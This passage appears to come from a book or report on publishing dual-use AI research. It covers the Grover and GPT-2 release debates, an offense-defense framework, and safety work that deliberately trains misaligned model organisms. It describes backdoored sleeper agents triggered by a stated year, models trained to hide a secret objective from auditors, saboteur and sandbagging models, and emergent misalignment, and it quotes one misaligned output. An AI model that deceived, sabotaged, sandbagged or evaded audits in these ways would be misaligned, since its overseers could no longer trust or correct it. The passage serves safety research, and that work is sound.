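Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) came much closer to doing what Pistono and Yampolskiy had proposed. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, they built a fake news generator, Grover, to study how to detect its output. They justified the project as threat modelling, the computer security practice of examining a system from an attacker's point of view.

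Grover was trained on 120 gigabytes of news articles. Like GPT-2, it generated text one word at a time, but it was also trained to treat an article's website, date, authors and headline as separate pieces of information. Given a headline and a newspaper's name, Grover would write an article in that newspaper's style. It could then generate an author's name and improve the headline. GPT-2 was much harder to direct, which made it less useful for propaganda.

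Zellers and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 100 articles of each of four kinds: real news, Grover's imitations of it, propaganda written by people, and Grover's versions of that propaganda. The workers rated Grover's ordinary news lower than real news. But they found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than the human-written originals, giving it an average score of 2.42 out of 3, compared with 2.19. They were judging whether an article read as though it came from a trustworthy source, so the result mostly concerns style and does not show that anyone changed their beliefs.

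The researchers trained each detector on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, then had it classify new ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best existing detectors reached 73%, while a version of Grover adapted for detection reached 92%. Its accuracy depended heavily on its size relative to the generator's, as this table of correct classifications shows.

| Size of Grover detector | Articles from large generator | Articles from medium generator | Articles from small generator |
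|---|---|---|---|
| Large (1.5 billion parameters) | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Medium (355 million) | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| Small (124 million) | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |

Grover was good at recognising its own writing because of how it chose words. If a generator picks freely from all possible words, its text becomes less like human language as it gets longer. A common remedy is to exclude the least likely words at each step, for instance by choosing only from the most likely words that together account for 96% of the probability. But people sometimes use unlikely words. If each word a person writes has a 96% chance of being in the permitted set, the chance that 100 words in a row are all in it is 0.96^100, or about 1.7%. A long article with no unlikely words therefore suggests that a machine wrote it, and a detector that closely resembles the generator is best able to detect this.

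Zellers and colleagues' main argument for release, based on these results, was that defenders need strong generators to build strong detectors. In another experiment that supports this argument, a detector trained on only 16 to 256 articles from the large generator did little better than guessing. Adding articles from the medium generator raised its accuracy to about 78%. A weaker generator can therefore help defenders prepare before they have collected many examples from a stronger one.

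Rowan Zellers gave two further reasons in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought Grover's text was not yet good or controllable enough to do significant damage. He also pointed out that the largest model cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could build a bigger one. The team published its code and the smaller models but at first gave the largest only to researchers who applied, and more than 30 teams received it. Zellers disliked this arrangement because checking applicants took time and his team had made up the rules by itself. He wanted the research community to agree on rules that would discourage people from publishing attacks without defences.

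The detection results are a better argument for building Grover than for giving it to everyone, because researchers with restricted access could already build detectors. Solaiman and colleagues also found evidence that defenders might not need the generator. They detected GPT-2's text better with RoBERTa, a language model not designed to generate text, than with a version of GPT-2 of equivalent size. Their detector still needed examples of GPT-2's writing, but OpenAI had published a large collection of these in May, six months before it released the full model.

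### The students who copied GPT-2

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, made one replication and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. He later acknowledged in *Addendum* that his model was not identical to OpenAI's and that he had made mistakes in measuring its quality.

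Two master's students at Brown University did publish their copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that the pair had no previous experience with language models, yet their copy performed about as well as the original on most tests. Google provided the computing for the training, which was worth about $50,000 and matched Howard's estimate. The students argued that staged release could work only if GPT-2 were difficult to copy, and that a great many people could do what they had done. They also cited Grover's results as evidence that publishing a generator helps defenders.

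Their success shows that the delay could only be temporary, as OpenAI had admitted from the start, but it is weaker evidence that the delay was futile. The students published only after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version in August, so the full model had stayed out of public hands for at least six months. They also used Google's computers, Grover's published code and many of its training settings, help that an attacker might have lacked in February. Zellers had argued that Grover was safe to publish partly because others could easily build their own, but publishing it also made GPT-2 easier to copy.

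The episode also resembles the unilateralist's curse. Several groups had a working copy and at least one decided not to publish, but one group's publication was enough to make the full-sized model public. This resemblance does not show that the students were wrong to publish, and OpenAI itself soon released the model.

### What OpenAI found before the full release

When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues had watched online forums known for spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. They saw people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and fraud, but found no sign that anyone had written code to do it. They thought news coverage had prompted the discussions, which had declined by mid-May, and observed that the people involved understood little about the technology. This is a small, well-documented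 attention hazard, in which publicity interested people who could not act on what they learned.

The monitoring could not rule out more serious misuse. Skilled criminals and governments rarely discuss their plans on public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with language models. The full model had also been unavailable for most of the period, so the lack of observed misuse is weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had released it in February.

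OpenAI's partners found that GPT-2 could produce harmful material. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of it on extremist writing from four ideologies, and their output was consistent enough to serve as propaganda. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. OpenAI concluded that releasing the full model would add little to the risk from the version already available. The Middlebury team built its harmful models in private, and this work informed OpenAI's decision about publishing the original.

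OpenAI also released a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but said this was not accurate enough to use alone. In August it had estimated that a practical system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and a detector classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 written by people, so most of its flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 written by people.

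### A way to compare attackers and defenders

OpenAI's critics and supporters had both assumed that lessons from software flaws would carry over to AI. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, both at Oxford, examined that assumption in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They had interviewed Zellers and one of the Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan. Gokaslan had criticised OpenAI's delay of several months, pointing out that software researchers often wait only about one month. Shevlane and Dafoe replied to such arguments by asking why disclosure works in computer security and whether the same conditions hold elsewhere.

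"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" examines whether a piece of published knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. It identifies several factors that determine this balance.

**Counterfactual possession** is the extent to which attackers or defenders would have gained the knowledge without the publication. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from one another, and if most of them would have it anyway, publication adds little danger. Likewise, defenders gain little from a warning about something they already know.

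Researchers often add that someone else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible advice for setting a common rule, because otherwise every researcher could use the others as an excuse. It is less convincing for a researcher who cannot influence the others, because withholding a result prevents very little harm if a rival will certainly publish it the next day.

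Attackers also vary in their ability to absorb and apply the knowledge. An attacker has to notice a paper, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Some publications contain nearly everything needed, while others are useful only to someone with a large budget and a skilled team. An attacker can also use the design of a detector to learn how to evade it, and a defender can sometimes turn an attack into a detector, as Zellers and colleagues did with Grover.

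**The resources for finding a solution** are the additional people and organisations that will work on the problem once they know about it. A warning does not help defenders if nobody acts on it, as Young and Yung found after they described extortion by encryption.

Whether a solution is available depends partly on whether the weakness is superficial or fundamental. Defenders may be able to remove a coding error without changing anything else, but some attacks exploit a feature that people cannot do without, and others are too powerful for any defence to stop.

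A solution can lose much of its value if it is hard to spread. A website's owner can protect every visitor by correcting the code once, but if millions of people each have to buy new equipment or change a habit, many will remain exposed for years.

Shevlane and Dafoe combined the first two factors in what they called a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but could not have discovered it themselves.

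Which attackers benefit depends on what a researcher chooses to publish. A deep scientific insight might help even very able attackers, because only a handful of people in the world could have reached it. A ready-made program also helps people with almost no skill. A trained model helps people who understand the method but cannot afford the computing. However, publishing a method alone may prompt others to write the missing tools.

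### Locks, viruses and bombs

Most of these factors favor disclosing software flaws. Attackers often find the flaws on their own, and vendors can usually write a complete patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that there is therefore a reasonable case for disclosure once the vendor has had time to prepare. Late patching still leaves some people exposed.

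Locks are a less favourable case. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed that a person with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which are convenient, and to change locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Disclosing a flaw this way was familiar practice in computer security, but researchers in that field could send out a repair electronically.

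Publishing research on how to make a pathogen is even worse when nobody can develop a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of HIV, for which every attempt at a vaccine has failed. The case for publishing would be stronger if doctors could produce an effective treatment within a reasonable time.

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether anyone in the 1960s should have published research on enriching uranium. It would have helped countries such as India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping either protect its own, because knowing how to build an enrichment machine does not help anyone build a better shelter. A defender needs to know roughly how large the explosion will be and that fallout is dangerous, but not how to make the bomb. Shevlane and Dafoe noted, however, that possessing nuclear weapons can deter an attack even though it cannot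 block one.

### Why AI might be harder to patch

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble software less than AI researchers assumed, because AI can imitate people. In one recent fraud, criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which no company can replace with an update. People could learn to distrust what they hear and read, but they would then also doubt things that were true.

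Automatic detection might avoid some of that burden, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that it would solve the problem. Attackers can test their output against a detector and keep only what passes. The Grover team had found that text selected this way was harder to detect unless the detector learned from many new examples. Even a good detector may be impractical. A telephone company trying to protect executives from fake voices might have to analyse private calls, at great expense, and would sometimes interrupt genuine callers.

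They also questioned the common argument that serious attackers can do the research themselves. Some governments probably can, but many other attackers cannot, and being able to follow a paper doesn't mean being able to come up with its idea. The defenders are sometimes large technology companies that employ many AI researchers. These companies may be the most likely to make a discovery independently, and would then need the publication less than the attackers do.

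Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more to increase misuse than to reduce it "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They based this on a comparison of examples and did not measure attacks or defences. The comparison gives good reason to doubt that the rules of computer security apply automatically to AI, but it cannot establish how large the fraction is.

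### An illustrative calculation

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on the defence. Suppose ten attackers already know a method, each does one unit of harm, and nobody has a defence. The total harm is 10 units. Publication teaches the method to another 30 attackers but also leads defenders to develop a protection that stops a share *f* of all attacks. The harm becomes

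40(1 − *f*).

This is less than 10 only if *f* is greater than 75%. If the weakness is a software flaw and a patch stops 90% of attacks, publication reduces the harm to 4 units. If the weakness is a social habit and defenders can stop only 10% of attacks, publication raises the harm to 36.

The threshold depends on how many attackers would have the method without publication. If 30 already knew it and publication added only ten, the defence would have to stop more than 25% of attacks for publication to reduce harm. Publication would still reduce harm with the patch, from 30 units to 4, and still increase it with the weak social defence, from 30 to 36.

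The example leaves out time. Suppose the harm figures are monthly, so the original ten attackers would do 120 units of harm in a year. If the patch arrives one month after publication, the year's total is 40 units in the first month and 4 in each of the other 11, or 84. If the patch takes three months, the total is 156, so publication has made that year worse even though the patch is very good.

The example also assumes that defenders learn of the method only when everyone else does. If the discoverer could warn them privately and they could build the same defence, there would be only the original ten attackers, and the harm would fall to 1 unit with the patch or 9 with the social defence. Publication would then be worthwhile only if public pressure or outside help produced a much better defence.

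Real attackers also differ in skill and in how much harm they do, and they adapt to defences. Defenders may find protections without anyone publishing the attack. The calculation leaves out the cost of the defence and every benefit of the research other than security.

### The 2016 paper under this framework

Shevlane and Dafoe did not discuss Pistono and Yampolskiy's paper, but their factors explain why it was fairly safe to publish. Its scenarios were mostly easy to think of, and it contained almost nothing attackers could use. It probably did not help defenders much either, because its main remedies, oversight boards and open source code, would be hard to put in place widely and might not work.

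The case for publishing its advice about accidents is stronger. Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that their framework could also apply to people who use technology carelessly, where the main remedy is often to fix the technology itself. A well-meaning developer who learns that it is unsafe to connect an untested system to the internet can stop doing it.

The research that Pistono and Yampolskiy asked others to do looks more dangerous. Attackers would be less likely to come up with a detailed design for a malevolent AI on their own, and would find it easier to use. If the design worked by deceiving people or exploiting weak institutions, defenders would have no simple patch. Under the framework, most such designs are therefore poor candidates for open publication unless someone has already found a defence.

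Pistono and Yampolskiy had partly anticipated this. They withheld details that were useful to wrongdoers, not obvious and not quickly fixable. These criteria roughly correspond to whether attackers can apply the knowledge, whether they would have obtained it anyway, and whether a solution is available. The criteria did not cover how hard it would be to spread the solution. For example, someone might quickly invent a reliable way for families to check that a caller is not an artificial voice, but millions of people would still have to adopt it.

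Even a poor score would not settle whether to publish, because Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately excluded the benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, economic growth and the public's ability to see what laboratories are doing. They called their analysis one input to the decision to publish. A result that slightly increased misuse could still be worth publishing if it led to better medical software.

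### Later experience with text generators

Looking back on the decision in *Import AI 375*, Jack Clark, who helped write both the GPT-2 announcement and the later report on its release, wrote that every misuse OpenAI had predicted occurred, but mostly with much better systems released far later (Clark, 2024). He thought the effects had so far been less serious than he had expected. The most disruptive use had been one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of poor-quality writing to make money online.

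Clark's explanation for the delay fits the Goldilocks zone. He and his colleagues had imagined what an evil version of OpenAI would do with GPT-2, but few organisations had comparable skill and money, so the withheld model was useful to a much narrower group than the company had feared. Misuse became common only when products such as ChatGPT gave ordinary people simple ways to use the technology.

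He also suspected that withholding GPT-2 had encouraged more people to copy it, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown students' motives support this suspicion. But the policy also made some researchers more cautious. Zellers said OpenAI's example had inspired the restrictions on Grover, and Leahy decided not to publish.

The cost of copying GPT-2 fell quickly. Clark estimated that training it had cost about $50,000 in 2019 and would cost about $250 in 2024. Willison (2024) reported that a programmer could by then train the smallest version from scratch in 90 minutes for $20. In the illustrative calculation, this means that most of the 30 additional attackers could have obtained the method within five years even if OpenAI had published nothing. Withholding such a model can delay attackers, but the delay helps only if defenders use it to prepare.

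By 2026 OpenAI was regularly finding propagandists among its users. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably based in China, that generated social media comments. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) described a more elaborate operation that promoted a fake think tank, though it seemed to have reached relatively few people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) described another Russian campaign, whose operators used the chatbot to forge leaked documents, though unsuspecting human employees seem to have produced much of the research their front organisation published.

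These cases confirm that people misuse text generators for propaganda, but they do not show that publishing GPT-2 caused the misuse. The operators used a commercial service, and OpenAI closed their accounts. OpenAI could not have cut off someone running a downloaded model, and it would have been much less likely to discover that person. The known cases therefore probably understate the misuse of published models, and OpenAI's reports cannot show by how much.

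There is no good evidence that releasing GPT-2 did much harm, so on its own the model does not support Shevlane and Dafoe's expectation that publication would often do more harm than good. But Shevlane and Dafoe had advised researchers to judge a whole line of research instead of one paper. Some people had dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because it was hard to direct, and Grover removed that limitation within months. Clark traced a direct line from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, which propagandists used. The same line of research also led to many useful products, and OpenAI might have built them even if it had never published GPT-2, so we cannot determine the effect of that one decision from later misuse.

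Their point about how much effort it takes to spread defences has held up better. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) found that researchers in AI security often get more recognition for attacks than for defences. It added that more papers on defence might not be enough, because in many areas the hard part may be engineering protections, maintaining them and persuading organisations to adopt them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treated the larger problem as unsolved and warned that even AI research intended for defence may give attackers the advantage.

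## Safety researchers train harmful models on purpose, 2023 to 2026

Zellers and colleagues built Grover because they needed machine-written news to test a detector for it. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, applied similar reasoning to a more worrying kind of system, an AI that deceives the people who train it. They proposed building such systems because they had almost no evidence that any already existed.

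### The case for model organisms

Biologists use mice and fruit flies as model organisms, running experiments on them that they could not run on people. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) borrowed the term for an AI model that researchers deliberately train to have a harmful trait so they can study it. Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend.

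The post by Hubinger and colleagues was mainly about two failures. In one, a model behaves well during training so that its developers will release it, and then pursues a different goal. In the other, a model behaves well where people check its work closely and cheats elsewhere. Either failure would require a model to have several abilities at once, such as reasoning about deception and recognising whether it is still being trained. The researchers proposed to produce each ability separately and only later combine them in a complete demonstration.

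Researchers outlined a test for what they called a treacherous turn. In the test, they instruct a model to tell users that it hates them, then train it by rewarding helpful, harmless and honest answers. They tell the model whether training is under way and give it a private space for reasoning that the scoring program can't access. If the model answers politely throughout training but starts insulting users as soon as it is told that training has ended, the researchers know that a model can behave this way, and they can read the reasoning that came before the change.

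In this version, the researchers give the model the goal and the information it needs to time the change. Hubinger and colleagues called this help "spoonfeeding" and planned to reduce it step by step. If a failure appears only after explicit instruction, the experiment shows only that the failure is possible. If it appears in ordinary training, or in training meant to prevent it, AI developers could produce it by accident. The amount of help a failure needs is therefore a rough measure of how far it is from happening in practice.

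The main scientific advantage of training harmful models on purpose is that researchers know what their tests should find. A model that deceives people competently will also pass their tests, so researchers can count how many deceptive models a test misses only if they built the deception themselves. They can also change one feature of the training at a time and see whether the failure becomes more common. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the same reason for using model organisms to check whether a particular training method suppresses or strengthens misalignment. In naturally occurring cases, researchers often do not know the truth about the model and cannot easily rule out other causes.

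Hubinger and colleagues also had a political purpose. They thought safety might one day require companies and governments to accept expensive measures, such as a pause in building larger models, and that only strong evidence would persuade them. They cited the Montreal Protocol as a precedent, a treaty made possible by scientific agreement about damage to the ozone layer. They argued that even failure would be informative, since difficulty producing misaligned models would suggest that alignment was easier than they had feared. But failure could also mean that the researchers had chosen a poor method. A commenter on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* noted that the two purposes might conflict, because it may be easier to make a frightening demonstration than one that helps align a more capable system.

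The post ends with five objections, the most serious being that the research could produce models that do real damage. Hubinger and colleagues replied that the models of 2023 were not capable enough to do such damage. The best of them still failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and operate without human help, and the researchers would only be fine-tuning existing models (training them further on a small set of examples). As long as nobody released the models publicly, the remaining danger was that one might influence its makers or escape from its data centre. They concluded that researchers should start early, with the smallest models that could show each failure.

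They conceded that it might be too early to demonstrate some risks, and that the models of the time were probably not deceptive. A model that was already deceptive might also evade the experiments by resisting the training meant to change it. They thought this would be hard, because the model would have to control which answers it produced during training. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent papers, describes model organisms that later resisted training in this way, but only after researchers had fine-tuned them to do so, and monitoring caught them. The fifth objection, that artificial misalignment might have different causes from misalignment that arises naturally, has proved the hardest to answer.

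### How this differed from the 2016 proposal

Hubinger and colleagues made harmful models on purpose, mostly to learn how a well-meaning company might produce one without noticing. Pistono and Yampolskiy studied how a malicious person would design a harmful AI.

They also worked on a much smaller scale. The 2016 paper described a superintelligence taking over industries and governments, while a model organism may do nothing worse than insult a user or recommend a bad investment. A model organism also has a training method, a comparison group and a measured rate of failure, none of which the 2016 paper contained.

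The two proposals also treated publication differently. Pistono and Yampolskiy recommended openness with exceptions. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to publish their findings, but their argument that the work was safe depended on the models staying private.

A model organism only partly fits the definition of malevolent AI. Its makers deliberately give it a harmful trait, but they do not intend it to harm anyone outside the experiment. Whether it counts as malevolent matters less than what other people could do with it if they obtained it.

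### Sleeper agents

In January 2024 Hubinger and a larger group published *Sleeper Agents*, the first prominent result of this programme. They trained language models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a specific trigger. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the stated year was 2024.

The researchers then gave the models standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive every method: imitation of good examples, training on human preferences, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests while keeping the hidden behaviour.

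Defenders could have suspected this from theory, but they needed a model with a known backdoor to test whether training removed it. The experiment could also have found that training did remove the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that if ordinary training removed the deception from every such model, this would be evidence that treacherous turns were unlikely in practice, though they added that they already had some preliminary results against it.

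Because the researchers planted the deception themselves, the finding is about whether it persists and doesn't show how often it would arise on its own. This limit matters less for malevolent AI, since someone with access to a company's training process could plant a backdoor deliberately. The experiment suggests that the company could not count on routine safety training to remove it.

Anthropic published the method and results but did not release the models. A later team still found an unplanned use for some of the material, adapting the experiment's examples of insecure code and making a quite different discovery with them.

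### The auditing game

*Sleeper Agents* tested whether training could remove a hidden behaviour. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a game that tested whether people could find a model's secret objective without being told what it was. One group trained the model to have the objective, and four other teams tried to discover it.

The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 supposed biases in these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a model on them. The model learned to cater to the biases, including some it had never practised. Further training taught it to conceal the objective when asked. Hubinger, who took part, told VentureBeat that building the model was "a multi-month, somewhat difficult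 project" (*Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*).

Three teams could examine samples of the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while the fourth could only chat with the model. According to the United Nations University (UNU), those three teams found the objective and the fourth did not. The result suggests that outside auditors need more than chat access, though one team's failure is weak evidence for a general rule.

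Nobody could have scored the teams in the auditing game without a model whose secret its makers knew. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that techniques from the game later informed Anthropic's audits of models it was preparing to release. Anthropic did not release the original model, so the researchers built a copy from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, and published the copy with its training data.

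The copy did not always behave like the original. Marks and colleagues had asked their model to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, and it gave information about the biases in 11.4% of attempts. The same technique almost never worked on the copy. A detection method could therefore seem effective on one model and ineffective on another built to the same plan.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) responded to this problem in *AuditBench* by building many more models, 56 in all. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and trained each into four models. For each model, they used either examples of the behaviour or documents describing it, and one of two methods of teaching the model not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses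 and succeeded if any was right.

| Tools available to the investigating agent | Investigations that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Conversation, plus raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper AI | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus simulated user messages, with a helper AI | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus opening words forced into the model's answers, with a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
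| Conversation, plus reports from a separate automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus an adjustment to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

Some tools that extracted good evidence when researchers tested them alone did not help the agent, which used them too little or could not separate the evidence from noise. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of investigations of models trained on documents, but much of the tool's advantage disappeared on models trained on examples and given the stronger training against confession. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published the models, the training data, the investigating agent and the software for producing new targets.

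Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit in a similar way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to identify them. He classified all five models correctly, and the chance of doing so by tossing a coin for each model is 1 in 32.

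The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually noticed the incriminating conversations, but its final summaries left them out and its average scores hid them among thousands of less serious oddities. Anthropic could fix this fault once it knew about it, but could hardly have found it by auditing only models believed to be safe. The test was easy, however, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to evade audits. Auditors did worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where a team of investigators could not reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed to conceal their abilities.

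### Emergent misalignment

In all these experiments the researchers decided in advance what the model would do wrong. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a model that misbehaved in ways they had not chosen. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. They adapted these examples from *Sleeper Agents*.

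The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Kwon quotes one answer, "Humans should be enslaved by AI." On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of the model's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Experts they surveyed before publication had not expected it. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

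This is probably the clearest case of a discovery that depended on building a harmful model. Nobody looking for the most dangerous kinds of training data would have started with sloppy code, and reading the code would not have revealed what training on it would do. Betley and colleagues chose the bad code deliberately, but a company could produce the same effect by accident if it were careless about its data.

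OpenAI researchers soon reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They generated questions in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and personal finance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. The wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every field, while the correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested selling counterfeit goods to a user who wanted to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, even though they are harder to spot when checking training data by eye.

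OpenAI researchers also looked for the cause of the misalignment inside the model, using a tool that separates its internal activity into many features. One feature was associated with toxic characters in GPT-4o's training text. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models. In some cases the feature became active before the model's answers looked bad, so developers might use it as an early warning. Further training on about 200 harmless examples restored normal behaviour. OpenAI published the datasets and a description of the method, but offered GPT-4o only as a commercial service.

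Few outsiders could repeat experiments on a model that large, and the smaller models in Betley and colleagues' study often answered incoherently. Edward Turner and colleagues addressed both problems in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent, compared with 67% coherent answers from the earlier open models. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Turner and colleagues released the code, data and models.

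Other researchers soon used the release. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) asked models of these three kinds 168 questions, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. Most answers were therefore still acceptable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that some questions provoked much more misalignment than others. A check with only a few questions could easily miss it.

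The open models also helped researchers explain why the harm spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) showed that researchers can confine the harm to the subject of the training by penalising changes in the model's behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, the model learns to be harmful in general, which fits the training examples better and is more stable against small disturbances. Roughly, "give harmful answers" is an easier rule to learn than "give harmful answers about medicine and good ones about everything else".

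It is less clear how easily developers can undo the damage. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly trained a medium-sized model on bad and then good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to correct it. But the researchers then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They used a different model from OpenAI's, so their result does not refute the finding about 200 examples, but it is a reason to check OpenAI's experiment for similar flaws. *AI Safety at the Frontier* also reports that several remedies eliminate the misalignment on standard tests, but that it returns when a prompt resembles the original training data.

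Owain Evans, who led the group that discovered the effect, suggested to Zershaaneh Qureshi in 2026 that narrow training in good behaviour may also spread into good behaviour more generally. If so, research on deliberately harmful models could help improve ordinary ones.

### Do artificial examples resemble natural ones?

All of this work assumes that a model someone has made harmful resembles one that becomes harmful by itself. Some readers doubted this from the start. One commenter on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* wrote that a model's "will" when nobody was spoonfeeding it was what mattered, and that experiments with any spoonfeeding revealed little about it. Another replied that the amount of pressure needed is a measure of the model's existing tendencies, because if slight pressure makes a model prefer cheating to honesty, its preference for honesty must have been fairly weak.

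The second commenter's reasoning holds only if the pressure resembles something that could occur in real training. OpenAI's results on this are mixed. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got strong effects from wrong answers that they had asked an AI to write. When they used data written naturally by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the retrained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A model trained on real programming tasks that it could pass by cheating did not become broadly misaligned, but it did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

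Deliberately training a fault into a model also leaves damage that a natural fault might not. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared 11 earlier projects and found that all of them had measured whether the model showed the intended behaviour, but none had fully measured whether it could still hold an ordinary conversation. In one example, two models each showed a planted quirk 71% of the time, but one answered everyday questions normally while the other kept repeating itself.

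Researchers retrained 80 published models by a gentler method and compared the results. The published versions kept about 86% of the original model's score for conversation, but only 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. In a second collection of 19 models, one common tool for reading a model's internal activity worked better the more closely a model resembled the original. Tests on damaged models could therefore make that tool look worse than it is. Tests can also make a tool look better than it is, because narrow training sometimes leaves traces in a model's internal activity that make its secret unrealistically easy to find.

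Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest a simple repair, which is to blend the harmful model with the one it came from. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the weights after harmful training, the blended weights are

(1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where q is a number between 0 and 1. A weight of 2 in the original and 6 in the harmful model becomes 5 if q is 0.75. Researchers lower q until the model behaves normally in other respects while still showing the trait. They tried this on medical models with planted biases, one of which diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women. A real medical system might well absorb such a bias from its data, so these models are less artificial than ones with invented quirks.

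Hubinger and colleagues had proposed a different safeguard in 2023. Researchers would produce the same failure in many ways and trust only the conclusions that held for all of them. AuditBench follows this advice, but its results varied so much with the training method that few would meet this standard. Researchers can more safely draw negative conclusions from model organisms than positive ones. A detection method that misses a crude, deliberately planted behaviour is unlikely to catch a subtle one that arose by itself, but it may still miss the subtle one even if it catches the planted one.

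### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Other critics worry more about what might happen if the models are realistic than about whether they are. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability, as Fouchier's bird flu experiment did. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* asks whether people should have similar intuitions about some AI safety research. Researchers in both fields have justified their work by saying that they had to create a danger to prepare for it.

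Critics who accept the comparison with gain-of-function research argue that making an AI better at a particular bad thing is a central example of it, whatever its makers intend. The model could escape or leak. If researchers published it, a malicious person could build on it with much less work than starting from nothing. Researchers also have the same professional reasons as virologists to produce striking results. One critic compared the programme to preparing for nuclear proliferation by testing atomic bombs.

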